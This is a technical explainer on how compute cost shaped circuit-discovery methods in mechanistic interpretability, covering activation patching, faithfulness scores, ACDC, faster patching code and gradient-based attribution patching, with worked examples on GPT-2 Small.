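# How compute cost shaped the choice of circuit discovery methods

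## Circuits, patching and the cost of running a model

Mechanistic interpretability is the study of how the internal parts of a trained neural network compute its outputs. One of its main tasks is circuit discovery, which means finding the small part of a network that produces a particular behaviour, such as choosing the right name at the end of a sentence. The most direct method is to alter each internal connection in turn, run the network again and see whether the behaviour changes. A small language model has tens of thousands of these connections and a large one has far more, so from about 2022 researchers began to replace this method with ones that need less compute. Judging what they gained and lost requires knowing how these models are built, what altering a connection measures, and how much compute it takes to run a model once.

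### A transformer as a graph

Nearly all of this work concerns transformers, the architecture behind current language models. A transformer splits text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and turns each token into a vector, a list of several hundred to tens of thousands of numbers. This vector is the starting value of a running sum that *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) calls the residual stream. Each token position has its own running sum, and every layer reads from it and adds its output to it. Attention heads, which run in parallel within a layer, move information between token positions. MLP layers (multilayer perceptrons) transform the vector at each position separately. After the last layer, the model converts the stream into logits, one score for every token in its vocabulary. The token with the highest logit is the model's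 top prediction for the next token.

Since the residual stream is a sum, the input of any component splits exactly into the contributions of all the components before it. Researchers can therefore treat the model as a graph in which the nodes are the attention heads and MLP layers, and an edge runs from each node to every node downstream of it. A circuit is a subgraph meant to account for one behaviour.

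GPT-2 small, the OpenAI model on which researchers have tested most circuit methods, has 12 layers, each with 12 attention heads and one MLP layer, for a total of 156 nodes. *Have Faith in Faithfulness* (Hanna, Pezzelle and Belinkov, 2024) counts 32,491 edges in the model. Each connection into a head counts as three edges because a head has three separate inputs: the query and key, which determine which tokens it attends to, and the value, which determines what it copies. Including edges from the token embedding, 31,320 edges go to the heads, 1,014 to the MLP layers and 157 to the final output. The number of edges grows roughly with the square of the number of nodes, so a model with ten times as many nodes has about a hundred times as many edges.

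### A sentence and its corrupted twin

Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022) introduced the standard test case, indirect object identification, in *Interpretability in the Wild*. The model reads "When John and Mary went to the store, John gave the bag to" and should continue with "Mary". A simple rule solves the task: find the names, discard the one that occurs twice, and output the other. Wang and colleagues traced the behaviour to 26 attention heads in GPT-2 small. *Reading Task Failure Off the Activations* (2026) uses the task because the answer is a single token, which is easy to score, and because there is an existing circuit to compare against.

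Nanda's *Attribution Patching* pairs this clean prompt with a corrupted one in which the second "John" becomes "Mary", which changes the right answer to "John". The metric is the logit of "Mary" minus the logit of "John". Wang and colleagues measured a mean difference of 3.56 in favour of the right name across 100,000 prompts of this type, and the right name had the higher logit on 99.3% of them.

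Much of the model's computation, such as detecting that the text is English or that a name is due next, raises both names' logits equally, so taking the difference cancels it out. Heimersheim and Nanda (2024), in *How to use and interpret activation patching*, also prefer the logit difference because it is a nearly linear function of the residual stream, so a component that adds one unit to it does so regardless of the other components' outputs. Probabilities lack this property because the same increase in a logit can raise a probability by 1 percentage point or by 40, depending on where it started.

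The choice of contrasting prompt matters as much as the metric, since patching cannot detect anything the two prompts share. Swapping John for Mary reveals the components that track which name is the indirect object. Using a third name, so that no name occurs twice, also reveals those that detect the repetition.

### One activation patch, step by step

Activation patching can measure the effect of a single attention head, such as head 9.9 (head 9 in layer 9, both counted from zero), which is among those that copy the answer to the end of the sentence. The model first runs on the clean prompt, and the output of every component is stored. It then runs on the corrupted prompt and gives a logit difference of, say, −3.6. In a third run, again on the corrupted prompt, the stored clean output replaces the output of head 9.9 at the last token. Layers 0 to 8 produce the same values as before, and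 everything downstream of the head changes. If the logit difference is now −1.6, the patch has an effect of 2.0. After the first two runs, each component patched takes one more run of the model.

Nanda patched the whole residual stream at one layer and one position at a time. This showed that the deciding information stays at the third name in the sentence, the only word that differs between the two prompts, until layers 7 and 8, where it moves to the final token. An edge patch is narrower because it replaces one node's contribution to a single receiver and leaves its contributions to all other receivers unchanged.

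The procedure also works the other way round, with corrupted values going into a clean run. Kramár, Lieberum and colleagues (2024), in *AtP*, define the effect of a node $n$ in this direction as

$$I(n) = L(M(x_{clean} \mid do(n \leftarrow n(x_{corrupted})))) - L(M(x_{clean}))$$

where $M$ is the model, $L$ the metric, and the *do* marks the overwritten value. They then average over many prompt pairs, which multiplies the cost again.

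Patching from clean to corrupted (denoising) finds values that are sufficient to restore the behaviour, while patching from corrupted to clean (noising) finds values that are necessary to keep it. Heimersheim and Nanda illustrate the difference with two components, A and B, that feed a third. If the third needs both, restoring A alone doesn't restore the behaviour but corrupting A alone breaks it, so only noising finds A. If either one is enough, corrupting A alone has no effect because B still works, but restoring A alone restores the behaviour, so only denoising finds A.

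### Faithfulness

Single patches suggest which edges belong in a circuit. To test the circuit as a whole, Hanna and colleagues run the model on the clean prompt and corrupt everything else at once. Along a circuit edge, a node receives whatever the sender computes in the current run. Along every other edge it receives the sender's value from the corrupted prompt. The circuit is faithful if the behaviour survives this, and the normalised score is

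$$\frac{m - b'}{b - b'}$$

where $m$ is the circuit's score on the metric, and $b$ and $b'$ are the full model's scores on the clean and the corrupted input. A value of 1 means that the circuit does as well as the whole model, and 0 that it does no better than the model on corrupted input.

Suppose the full model's logit difference is 3.6 on the clean prompt and −3.6 on the prompt with the names swapped, and the circuit's is 1.8. The circuit's faithfulness is (1.8 + 3.6) / (3.6 + 3.6) = 0.75, though it keeps only half of the original logit difference. If the corrupted prompt used a third name instead, leaving John and Mary about equally likely, $b'$ would be near 0 and the same circuit's faithfulness would be 0.5. A circuit with no preference between the names would have a faithfulness of 0.5 with the swapped names and 0 with the third name. Heimersheim and Nanda warn that this effect occurs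 in patching generally. A patch that only damages the model pulls the logit difference towards zero, which looks like partial recovery if the logit difference started out negative.

Faithfulness scores from different papers are not directly comparable. Wang and colleagues' often-cited 87% is a plain ratio of logit differences, 3.10 for the circuit to 3.56 for the full model. They replaced activations outside the circuit with averages over other prompts, not with values from a single corrupted version of the prompt. Scores can also exceed 1, because some heads lower the model's preference for the right answer, and a circuit that omits them may score higher than the full model.

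### A good estimate and a good circuit

Methods that use little compute generally give each edge a score that approximates its exact patch effect. The difference between the score and the exact effect is the approximation error. A small error does not guarantee that a method will find faithful circuits, or vice versa.

In the earlier case where either A or B is enough, corrupting only one of them changes nothing, so both have an exact effect of zero. A method that reproduces these effects perfectly has no approximation error, but the circuit built from its scores leaves out both components and fails. Something close to this happens in GPT-2 small. When Wang and colleagues knocked out all the heads that normally copy the name, the logit difference fell by only 5%, because backup heads took over.

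Large errors can also be harmless if they fall on the thousands of edges that no circuit would include. Hanna and colleagues compared two gradient-based estimates, and the one that gave more faithful circuits did not consistently have the lower error. It was better at picking out the few dozen edges that matter most. On a task that involves naming the category a word belongs to, one of their gradient-based circuits became fully faithful at 2,000 edges, which no circuit built from exact patch scores managed. They are wary of that result because the circuit may have become faithful by missing heads that work against the right answer. Still, it shows that exact patching, the standard for judging estimated scores, is not automatically the standard for judging circuits.

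### What one run costs

A forward pass is one run of the model from input to output. Each parameter (a trained weight) takes part in one multiplication and one addition per token, so a model with $N$ parameters needs about $2N$ operations per token. A backward pass goes from the output back towards the input and computes gradients, which measure how the output would respond to a small change in each internal value. *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (2020) gives the usual rule of thumb that a backward pass takes twice as many operations as a forward pass, bringing the total for both to $6N$ per token. *TESSERA v2* (2026) splits the backward part into $2N$ for the gradients of the activations and $2N$ for those of the weights. Training needs both, but estimating patch effects needs only the activation gradients, so in principle that backward pass could take about as many operations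 as a forward pass, though Nanda counts it as the usual two forward passes.

These rules can be used to estimate the compute needed for an exhaustive sweep. GPT-2 small has about 85 million parameters outside its embeddings, and the example sentence is about 15 tokens long, so a forward pass takes about 2.5 billion operations. Patching all 32,491 edges, with one forward pass each, takes about 80 trillion operations. An H100, a common data-centre GPU, can in theory do that in less than a tenth of a second, and can do it for a thousand prompt pairs in about a minute and a half.

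Kramár and colleagues count 2.7 billion nodes in Chinchilla, a language model with 70 billion parameters, when they treat every neuron at every position of a 1,024-token prompt as a separate node. Running one forward pass per node for a single pair of prompts would take about 4 × 10²³ operations, or some 12 years on the same H100 at full speed. The amount of arithmetic therefore rules out exact patching at this level of detail in large models, but it does not explain why anyone would find patching GPT-2 small computationally demanding.

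### Why small runs waste a GPU

A GPU reaches its rated speed only on large matrix multiplications, because it has to fetch each weight from memory before using it, and fetching is slow compared with arithmetic. According to *All About Rooflines*, a chapter of the online textbook *How To Scale Your Model* (2025), an H100 can perform about 989 trillion operations per second but fetch only 3.35 trillion bytes, so it must do roughly 300 operations per byte to keep its arithmetic units busy. A weight usually takes up two bytes and is used in two operations per token, so the GPU has to process around 300 tokens together to reach that ratio, and more for narrow matrices such as those in GPT-2 small. For a single layer, NVIDIA's *GPU Performance Background User's Guide* lists 315 operations per byte with a batch of 512 inputs and 1 operation per byte with one input.

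For the 15-token example, fetching GPT-2 small's weights takes about 0.05 milliseconds and the arithmetic takes about 0.003. The chip's arithmetic units are idle about 95% of the time, so it could process several more prompts in the same pass with almost no added time.

Software also spends time deciding what to run next, which is called overhead. He (2022), in *Making Deep Learning Go Brrrr From First Principles*, estimates that an A100, an older GPU, could do 9.75 million operations in the time Python takes to do one addition. Programs usually queue work ahead of the GPU, which hides the overhead as long as each piece of work is large. On a model as small as GPT-2 small, overhead probably takes longer than either fetching data or arithmetic.

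Patching can further increase the compute needed to run a model. Ordinary code stacks all the heads of a layer into one matrix product, which Elhage and colleagues note is more efficient than treating them separately, although separate heads are easier to understand. Edge patching has to treat them separately because each receiving head must get its own mixture of clean and corrupted inputs.

### Which patches can run together

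A sweep that patches one edge at a time on an otherwise intact model parallelises well because no patch depends on the result of another. A single batch can hold hundreds of copies of the prompt, each with a different edge patched, and only memory limits its size. Different prompt pairs can also share a batch.

Other procedures must run in sequence because each step depends on earlier results. Wang and colleagues worked backwards from the output. They first looked for heads that affect the logits directly, then for heads that affect the queries of those heads, then for heads that supply values to the second group. They could test every head in a round at once, but they needed the results of each round to set up the next. ACDC (Automatic Circuit DisCovery), a greedy search over edges, has far more sequential steps. It tests each edge on a model that already lacks the edges it has rejected,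 which can take tens of thousands of steps. A batch can still hold many prompts, but it can test only one edge, and the program cannot queue the next run until the current one finishes.

Hanna and colleagues point out that scoring each edge independently may give a less accurate circuit than a search like ACDC, which waits for each result before testing the next edge. For example, if either edge A or edge B is enough to produce a behaviour, ACDC removes A because doing so has no effect. It then tests B with A already gone and keeps B because the behaviour collapses without it. The batched sweep discards both edges, even if its patches are exact, because it tests each one against the intact model, where the other edge still produces the behaviour.

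## Exact patching and automated search, 2020 to 2023

Activation patching came into language-model research in 2020. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (2026) traces it to Vig and colleagues, who studied gender bias that year, and to Meng and colleagues, who studied how GPT models recall facts in 2022. *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust* (Miller, Chughtai and Saunders, 2024) reports that Vig and colleagues patched attention heads and single neurons, while Meng and colleagues patched whole layers at chosen tokens and corrupted inputs by adding random noise to the token embeddings. Both groups patched nodes, so they could tell which components mattered but not which components fed into which others.

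The 2022 study of indirect objects by Wang and colleagues also examined the connections between attention heads. They reasoned that the task only requires moving information between tokens, so they counted only attention heads as nodes and treated the MLP layers as part of the links between heads.

*Towards Automated Circuit Discovery for Mechanistic Interpretability* (Conmy, Mavor-Parker and colleagues, 2023) describes the routine that this and similar studies followed. Researchers choose a behaviour, a set of prompts and a metric. They decide how finely to divide the model, for example into heads and MLP layers or into single neurons. Then they patch, starting at the output and working back through the parts that affect the metric. They repeat the process with other prompts or a finer division until the explanation satisfies them.

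Researchers did much of this work by hand. Heimersheim and Janiak, who studied how a small model completes the documentation of a Python function, proposed a circuit of specific edges but had no software that could test it. Conmy began automating the search soon after finishing work on the indirect-object study, according to his early notes, *Automatic patching for discovering circuits*. Conmy and colleagues identify the amount of human inspection as the obstacle. Their algorithm, ACDC, automates the patching step and leaves the choice of prompts and the interpretation of the result to people. It saves researchers' time but uses more compute, because it goes through all the edges, whereas a person would follow only the promising ones.

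### ACDC, line by line

ACDC takes a graph $G$ of the model, a set of clean prompts with a corrupted partner for each, and a threshold $\tau$. It compares a candidate circuit $H$ with the full model by the KL divergence between their predictions:

$$D_{KL}(G \| H) = \sum_t p_G(t) \log \frac{p_G(t)}{p_H(t)}$$

Here $p_G(t)$ and $p_H(t)$ are the probabilities that the full model and the circuit give to $t$ as the next token. ACDC averages the sum over all prompts. The divergence is zero if the predictions are identical, and positive otherwise. The search then runs as follows.

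1. Set $H$ equal to $G$, so that the circuit starts with every edge.
2. Sort the nodes from output to input.
3. Take the first node $v$ in this order, and go through the nodes $w$ that have an edge into it.
4. Remove the edge from $w$ to $v$ on trial, which means that $v$ receives $w$'s output from the corrupted prompt. Call the result $H_{new}$. All edges that the search has already removed stay corrupted.
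5. Run the model and remove the edge for good if $D_{KL}(G \| H_{new}) - D_{KL}(G \| H) < \tau$. Otherwise put it back.
6. Continue with the next edge into $v$, then with the next node, until none are left. The remaining edges are the circuit.

Suppose that $\tau$ is 0.0575 and the current circuit has a divergence of 0.20. Removing one edge raises the divergence by 0.03, which is less than $\tau$, so the search removes the edge and 0.23 becomes the new baseline. Removing the next edge would raise the divergence by 0.08, to 0.31, so the search keeps that edge. The threshold limits the increase from each removal but not the total increase, so ten removals that each add 0.03 would add 0.3.

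Each test takes one forward pass per prompt, since the baseline is known from an earlier step. A node that has lost all its outgoing edges can no longer affect the output, so its incoming edges can be removed without a test. There are therefore at most as many tests as edges.

In theory, a plain sweep takes about as much compute as ACDC. *Circuit Stability Characterizes Language Model Generalization* (2025) gives the total as $n \times k$ forward passes for $n$ prompts and $k$ components. These passes can run in parallel, whereas ACDC has to wait for each result before running the next test, because the result may change both $H$ and the baseline.

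### What ACDC recovered

The best-known result concerns a task that Hanna, Liu and Variengien had already studied by hand. Given "The war lasted from 1517 to 15", GPT-2 Small continues with a two-digit number above 17. ACDC kept 68 of the model's roughly 32,000 edges. All 68 were in the manual circuit, and they covered all five of its component types. They made up about a quarter of the manual circuit, which has 262 edges as Conmy and colleagues encode it.

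On the indirect object task, a run with a threshold of 0.0575 kept nine attention heads, all among the 26 in the manual circuit. The run took 8 minutes on an A100, using 50 prompts from one sentence template and without separating each head's query, key and value inputs. Runs that kept more than a tenth of the edges sometimes took several hours.

Mathwin and colleagues also used ACDC to study a behaviour that nobody had yet explained, which is how GPT-2 Small continues "So Dave is a really great friend, isn't" with "he". They found that the information about gender passes from the name to the word "is", where an MLP layer in the middle of the model processes it, and then to the end of the sentence. They checked this against the attention patterns of the unpatched model and with further patching.

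Compute already limited how much detail these searches could show. For the Python task, Conmy and colleagues did not treat each token position as a separate node, because the prompts are long and doing so would have made the search much slower. As a result, ACDC couldn't show that one head does different jobs at two positions, which Heimersheim and Janiak had found by hand.

### Thresholds, metrics and negative heads

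For a broader test, Conmy and colleagues ran ACDC at a range of thresholds and checked which edges of the manual circuits it kept. They summarised the results as an area under the curve (AUC), which is 1 if the method separates the manual circuit's edges perfectly from all others and about 0.5 if it guesses at random. They also varied the metric and whether a removed edge carried a value from the corrupted prompt or zeros.

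| Task | KL divergence, corrupted values | Task's own metric, corrupted values | KL divergence, zeros |
|---|---|---|---|
| Indirect objects | 0.869 | 0.589 | 0.539 |
| Greater-Than | 0.853 | 0.461 | 0.701 |
| Python documentation | 0.982 | 0.972 | 0.906 |

On two of the three tasks, changing either setting makes a large difference. The 68-edge circuit for Greater-Than came from a run with the task's own metric, which did worse than guessing across all thresholds taken together. The circuit therefore shows what ACDC can do at a well-chosen threshold, but a researcher with no manual circuit for comparison would not know which threshold to choose.

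The scores were poor partly because the search can push a task metric past the full model's value. When Conmy and colleagues optimised the logit difference on the indirect object task, some circuits scored above 15, compared with 4.11 for the full model. Such circuits do the task better than the model does, so they describe it poorly.

The same mechanism makes ACDC miss negative heads, which lower the logit of the right answer. Removing one improves the logit difference, so the search always discards it, and Conmy and colleagues found no threshold at which ACDC kept it. Under KL divergence, removing a negative head does count as damage, but so little that ACDC kept these heads only at very low thresholds. At a threshold of about 0.004, the circuit had 443 edges and also included several heads that the manual study had not listed. *APP* (2025) repeats both criticisms, that automated circuits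 can be noisy and that they may lack negative components.

On the Python task, ACDC's results depend heavily on the threshold, even though the AUC is high. The small model has 1,377 edges. At a threshold of 0.005, ACDC kept 258 of them, and the circuit's mean logit difference was 0.58, close to the model's 0.48. At 0.095 it kept 34 edges and the mean logit difference was −1.7, meaning that on average the circuit gave a wrong answer a higher logit than the correct one. Yet those 34 edges closely match the manual circuit, which has 37 edges and a logit difference of −1.6. Neither circuit is faithful to the model, so matching a manual circuit is weak evidence that a search has worked.

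The circuit ACDC finds also depends on the order of its tests. It normally tests the higher-numbered heads in a layer first, but Conmy and colleagues got better circuits on one task by reversing the order. In a toy model with two interchangeable heads, ACDC kept only the one it tested last.

Some of ACDC's apparent failures come from the reference circuit it is scored against. Conmy and colleagues also tested ACDC on tiny transformers whose weights a compiler had written from a known program. ACDC recovered the circuits perfectly when it replaced values with zeros, but poorly when it replaced them with values from a corrupted prompt. Miller and colleagues found that the reference circuit for one of these models included an edge that carries only token positions. Positions are the same in both prompts, so swapping in the corrupted value changes nothing. With that edge removed from the reference,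 ACDC scored perfectly.

### Counting the edges

The cost of the search depends mainly on the number of edges, which follows from the architecture. Take a model with $L$ layers, each with $H$ attention heads followed by one MLP layer. A head in layer $l$, counting from zero, receives input from the token embedding and from the $H + 1$ nodes in each of the $l$ layers before it. That makes $1 + l(H+1)$ senders, and each of them has three edges to the head, for the query, key and value. Summing over all heads gives

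$$E_{heads} = 3H\left[L + (H+1)\frac{L(L-1)}{2}\right]$$

The MLP layer also receives input from the heads in its own layer, which brings its senders to $(l+1)(H+1)$, and the output receives input from every node and the embedding:

$$E_{MLP} = (H+1)\frac{L(L+1)}{2}, \qquad E_{output} = 1 + L(H+1)$$

For GPT-2 Small, these formulas give 32,491 edges, the same count as Hanna, Pezzelle and Belinkov. Conmy and colleagues report 32,923. The extra 432 edges, exactly three per head, are probably bookkeeping edges within each head. Miller and colleagues mention such edges as the reason the ACDC code counts edges differently from theirs.

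Most edges lead into heads, and for large models the number of these edges approaches $1.5 L^2 H^2$. CodeLlama-13B, a code-writing model from Meta with 13 billion parameters, has 40 layers of 40 heads, so the approximation gives 3.84 million edges and the full formulas give 3,877,661. Bhaskar, Wettig and colleagues (2024), in *Finding Transformer Circuits with Edge Pruning*, report 3,872,820. The difference of 4,841 equals the number of edges that leave the token embedding.

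The maximum number of tests in ACDC therefore grows with the square of the number of nodes, as the number of edges does. CodeLlama-13B, for example, has about 10.5 times as many nodes as GPT-2 Small and 119 times as many edges. The first version of *Attribution Patching Outperforms Automated Circuit Discovery* (Syed, Rager and Conmy, 2023) incorrectly stated that the number of passes grows exponentially with the number of nodes. The version published in 2024 omits that sentence.

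The number of possible circuits grows exponentially with the number of edges. A graph with 32,491 edges has $2^{32491}$ subgraphs, a number nearly 9,800 digits long, and ACDC avoids checking them all by deciding on one edge at a time. The number of complete paths from input to output also grows exponentially with the number of layers, which is why Miller and colleagues left out tests that patch whole paths.

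### From GPT-2 Small to 13 billion parameters

Bhaskar and colleagues timed ACDC on GPT-2 Small as a baseline for their own method. With 200 indirect-object prompts, it took 18,783 seconds, a little over five hours, on one H100. They did not run it on CodeLlama-13B. A rough estimate for that model assumes the same prompts, 119 times as many tests, and about 110 times as long per test, because the model has about 110 times as many parameters. Searching for a single circuit at a single threshold would then take 18,783 × 119 × 110 seconds, or nearly eight years, on one GPU. Dividing the prompts among 32 GPUs would at best reduce that to three months.

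The second assumption is probably too pessimistic. Small models leave most of a GPU idle, so a larger model would use the hardware better and each test would take less than 110 times as long. If each test took no longer than on GPT-2 Small, the search would finish in 26 days. The actual time lies between these extremes and depends heavily on the software.

Finer graphs are too large to search under any assumption. Testing each of the 2.7 billion neuron nodes that Kramár and colleagues count in Chinchilla would take years on one GPU. Searching over edges would take far longer, because a 1,024-token prompt has about 3.5 million billion direct links between neurons at the same token position alone.

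### Faster code for the same search

Much of the running time came from how the search programs ran the model. Bhaskar and colleagues' run took at least 0.58 seconds per test. At its rated speed, an H100 would do the arithmetic for 200 prompts of 15 tokens in about half a millisecond, roughly a thousandth of that time. The rated speed is for 16-bit numbers, and ACDC normally uses 32-bit ones, which take longer to process, but this explains only part of the gap. Syed and colleagues left a plain sweep of GPT-2 Small out of their comparison because it took too much compute, though the arithmetic it needs is small by the standards of current GPUs.

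Miller and colleagues addressed this with AutoCircuit, a library for patching edges. The official ACDC code uses hooks, which are functions that run each time the model reaches a certain component. AutoCircuit replaces them with a few large array operations, which Miller's blog post *How To Do Patching Fast* explains. One array holds every node's output on the corrupted prompt, and another collects the outputs in the current run. Each receiving node has a mask, with a 1 for each incoming edge to patch and a 0 for the rest. The program subtracts the current outputs from the corrupted ones, multiplies the differences by the mask and adds their sum to the node's input. This can patch any set of edges in one forward pass, in the same time regardless of the set's size.

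AutoCircuit also avoids repeating work. ACDC starts at the output, so while it tests edges into the last layers, the earlier layers still compute the same results as in the full model. AutoCircuit can store those results and rerun only the layers from the receiving node onwards. The saving is larger because later layers have more incoming edges than earlier ones. If every layer takes equally long, this reduces the computation in GPT-2 Small to about 36% of what full passes would need.

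Miller and colleagues report that their version of ACDC is significantly faster than the official one on a two-layer model with only half a million parameters. Miller expects a similar ratio for larger models but found the official code too slow to test this fully on GPT-2, and notes that the comparison reflects the effect of storing layers as well as the patching method. ACDC still has to run the same number of tests in the same order.

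Other researchers have reduced the number of components to search. *Failure by Interference* (2025), a study of why language models make mistakes with brackets, used exact patching only on attention heads and kept every MLP layer in the circuit to limit compute. Faster gradient-based estimates had not given reasonably faithful circuits. *APP* first prunes the model to the parts needed for a task, then applies patching. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* mentions ACC++, a method by Franco and colleagues that traces connections between heads from the weights and a single forward pass, without patching.

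Wang, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *PAHQ*, kept ACDC's full search and reduced the compute needed for each test by using less precise numbers. Storing everything in 8 bits instead of 32, however, lowered the AUC on indirect objects from 0.98 to 0.53, close to guessing. They give the smallest step that the 8-bit format can represent as about 0.016, so the effect of removing an edge often rounds to zero. Small differences also vanish when the model adds them to the much larger values in the residual stream.

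PAHQ therefore keeps 32-bit precision only for the head whose outgoing edge is under test, using 8 bits for all other heads and 16 bits for the rest of the model. It stores the precise weights outside the GPU, and fetching them for each test would cancel most of the gain. But ACDC goes through the edges in a known order, so the program can fetch the next head's weights while the GPU works on the current test. This overlap, together with a similar one between the high-precision and low-precision calculations, cut the time for a run from 94 minutes to about 20.

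On GPT-2 Small, PAHQ cut the time for a full search from 99 minutes to 21 and memory use from 6.2 to 4.2 gigabytes. The AUC fell from 0.98 to 0.96 on the indirect object task and from 0.95 to 0.89 on the Python task. Wang, Yang and colleagues acknowledge that PAHQ makes searches of moderately larger models feasible but does not solve the problem for models with tens or hundreds of billions of parameters. If the eight-year estimate for CodeLlama-13B is right, a search of that model would still take more than a year and a half with the same speed-up.

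## Attribution patching, 2022 to 2023

Faster code and lower precision reduce the compute time of each model run, but ACDC still needs up to one run per edge. Attribution patching estimates the effects of any number of patches from three passes through the model. Nanda developed it at Anthropic in February and March 2022, after his colleague Chris Olah suggested looking at gradient-based approximations. It therefore predates ACDC, although researchers did not build an automated circuit search on it until 2023.

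Kramár and colleagues trace the approximation back to Figurnov and colleagues in 2016 and Molchanov and colleagues in 2017, who wanted to make image-recognition networks run faster by leaving parts out. Michel, Levy and Neubig used gradients in 2019 to decide which attention heads to prune. Conmy and colleagues tested an adapted version of that method, and it was worse than ACDC at recovering the circuits that researchers had found by hand for indirect object identification and Greater-Than.

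### A straight line instead of a rerun

Take one activation $a$, such as the output of a head at the last token, and hold the rest of the prompt's computation fixed up to that point. The metric is then a function $f(a)$ of that activation alone. Let $a_{corr}$ and $a_{clean}$ be its values on the corrupted and clean prompts, and $\delta = a_{clean} - a_{corr}$ the difference. Exact patching measures $f(a_{corr} + \delta) - f(a_{corr})$ by running the model with the new value. A Taylor expansion writes the same quantity as a series:

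$$f(a_{corr} + \delta) - f(a_{corr}) = \delta \cdot \nabla f(a_{corr}) + \tfrac{1}{2}\, \delta^{\top} H \delta + \dots$$

Here $\nabla f$ is the gradient, which gives the slope of the metric in each direction, and $H$ is the matrix of second derivatives, which describes how those slopes change. Attribution patching keeps only the first term:

$$\text{estimated effect} = (a_{clean} - a_{corr}) \cdot \nabla f(a_{corr})$$

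In GPT-2 small, a head adds 768 numbers to the residual stream at each position. The estimate multiplies the change in each number by its gradient and adds up the 768 products. The approximation error is the sum of the later terms of the Taylor series. For patches in the other direction, from corrupted to clean, the gradient comes from the clean prompt.

Attribution patching runs the model forward once on the clean prompt and once on the corrupted prompt, recording every activation each time. A single backward pass on the corrupted run then gives the gradient of the metric with respect to every activation, because the chain rule works back from the metric through each layer in turn. Estimating the effect of each patch then takes a subtraction, a multiplication and a sum, without running the model again.

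Because the formula is linear, an attention layer's score is the sum of its heads' scores, and a head's score is the sum of its scores at each position. A researcher can therefore look at the model in more or less detail without running it again. Scores from different layers can't be added this way, because the gradient at an earlier head already includes that head's effect through later heads.

### Where the line misses

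Suppose that a head copies "Mary" to the output in proportion to its attention to that name, and that full attention adds 4 to the logit difference. Attention weights come from a function called softmax, which turns raw attention scores into shares that sum to 1. As Nanda points out, softmax reduces to an S-shaped curve if only one score $s$ varies. The head's contribution is then

$$f(s) = \frac{4}{1 + e^{-s}}$$

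The table compares the exact effect of changing $s$ with the estimate from the slope at the starting point.

| Change in attention score | Exact effect | Estimated effect |
|---|---|---|
| 0 to 0.4 | 0.39 | 0.40 |
| 0 to 4 | 1.93 | 4.00 |
| −4 to 2 | 3.45 | 0.42 |
| 2 to −4 | −3.45 | −2.52 |

For a small change, the estimate is nearly perfect. For the change from 0 to 4, it is twice too large because the line keeps rising after the curve levels off. The error is more serious for the change from −4 to 2. At −4, the head gives "Mary" about 2% of its attention and the curve is almost flat, so the estimate is close to zero. The patch actually raises the attention to 88% and adds 3.45 to the logit difference, so a ranking by estimated effect would place this head far too low. Patching in the opposite direction gives an estimate six times as large for the same pair of values, because the curve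 is steeper at 2 than at −4.

### The 30,000-fold saving

Nanda estimates how much attribution patching reduces compute for GPT-2 XL, which has 1,200 heads (48 layers with 25 each). Patching every head at every position of a 100-token prompt takes 120,000 forward passes. Attribution patching takes two forward passes and one backward pass, which he counts as two more forward passes, for a total of about four, or 30,000 times fewer. For the model's 307,200 neurons, the same calculation gives a reduction of nearly 8 million-fold.

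He calls the comparison somewhat unfair to exact patching, because researchers can choose their patches more cleverly. They can first patch each head at all positions at once, which takes 1,200 passes, and then test individual positions only for the heads that matter. If 20 heads matter, testing each at 100 positions takes another 2,000 passes, and the saving falls to 800-fold. Patching whole layers before single heads could reduce it further.

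For small models, saving compute may make little practical difference. GPT-2 small has 144 heads, so patching each at every position of a 15-token sentence takes 2,160 short runs, which fit into a few batches on a modern GPU. Nanda considers exact patching acceptable for small models and coarse patches. He argues for gradients when the model is large or the detail is fine, such as single neurons or the connections between every pair of heads.

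### What Nanda claimed

Nanda presented attribution patching as a tool for generating hypotheses. Researchers would use it to narrow down the components that might matter, then check the highest-scoring ones with exact patches or stricter tests. He did not claim that it was better than exact patching or always reliable. A false positive would lead to one unnecessary check, but researchers might never examine a component that the estimate wrongly scored near zero, so he considered false negatives the main danger.

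His evidence came from the indirect object task in GPT-2 small. The estimates were good for the outputs of heads, for their queries, keys, values and attention patterns, and for the outputs of most layers. They were poor for whole residual streams and the first MLP layer.

Nanda attributes the failure on residual streams partly to layer normalisation, which rescales the stream to a standard size before each component uses it. Rescaling cancels any change in the stream's length, so the gradient along the stream's own direction is zero. This hardly matters for a single head, whose output is usually almost at right angles to the stream. But a patch of the whole stream swaps one large vector for another, and much of the difference can lie along the original direction. His team had expected patches of the stream near the final layer to be almost exact, because the model does little further computation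 there, and was surprised that layer normalisation ruined the estimates.

According to Nanda, the first MLP layer in GPT-2 small works much like an extension of the token embedding. Its output depends largely on which of about 50,000 tokens is present. An output halfway between those for "John" and "Mary" may not correspond to anything the model can use, so the gradient at one name poorly predicts the effect of switching to the other.

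Nanda also argued that attribution patching mostly fails where exact patching fails too. For example, if a behaviour needs two features at once, neither method finds them when the researcher restores one at a time. The flat part of the attention curve is an exception, because an exact patch would measure the 3.45 correctly. Kramár and colleagues later confirmed that such exceptions cause many false negatives, and addressed them in a modified method, AtP*.

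Later tests found that attribution patching's accuracy varies widely. Zhang and Wang (2026), in *When Attribution Patching Lies*, measured the average error on the five components with the largest exact effects, as a share of the range of exact effects. It was 15–22% for indirect object identification in five models, but 42–69% for factual recall. The prompts may also have contributed to the difference, since the indirect object prompts differed by a swapped name, whereas the factual prompts had one word replaced by a random token. *Do Vision-Language-Action Models Understand Instructions?* (2026) reports a more complete failure in π0.5, a model that turns camera images and written instructions into robot actions. The correlation between estimated and exact effects was 0.09, statistically indistinguishable from zero.

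### From nodes to edges

Nanda's write-up already contained a formula for edges and a first trial on indirect objects. In 2023, Syed and colleagues turned this into a search method called edge attribution patching (EAP), in a project that grew out of a hackathon attempt to combine attribution patching with ACDC. EAP estimates the effect of corrupting the edge from a sender $u$ to a receiver $v$ as

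$$(z'_u - z_u) \cdot \nabla_v L$$

where $z_u$ and $z'_u$ are the sender's outputs on the clean and corrupted prompts, and $\nabla_v L$ is the gradient of the metric with respect to the receiver's input on the clean prompt.

All edges into the same receiver share one gradient, because the receiver's input is a sum and a change in any term changes the sum by the same amount. GPT-2 small has 445 such inputs: three for each of its 144 heads, one for each of its 12 MLP layers and one for the final output. One backward pass gives the gradients for all of them. Multiplying each gradient by the differences in the senders' outputs scores all 32,491 edges.

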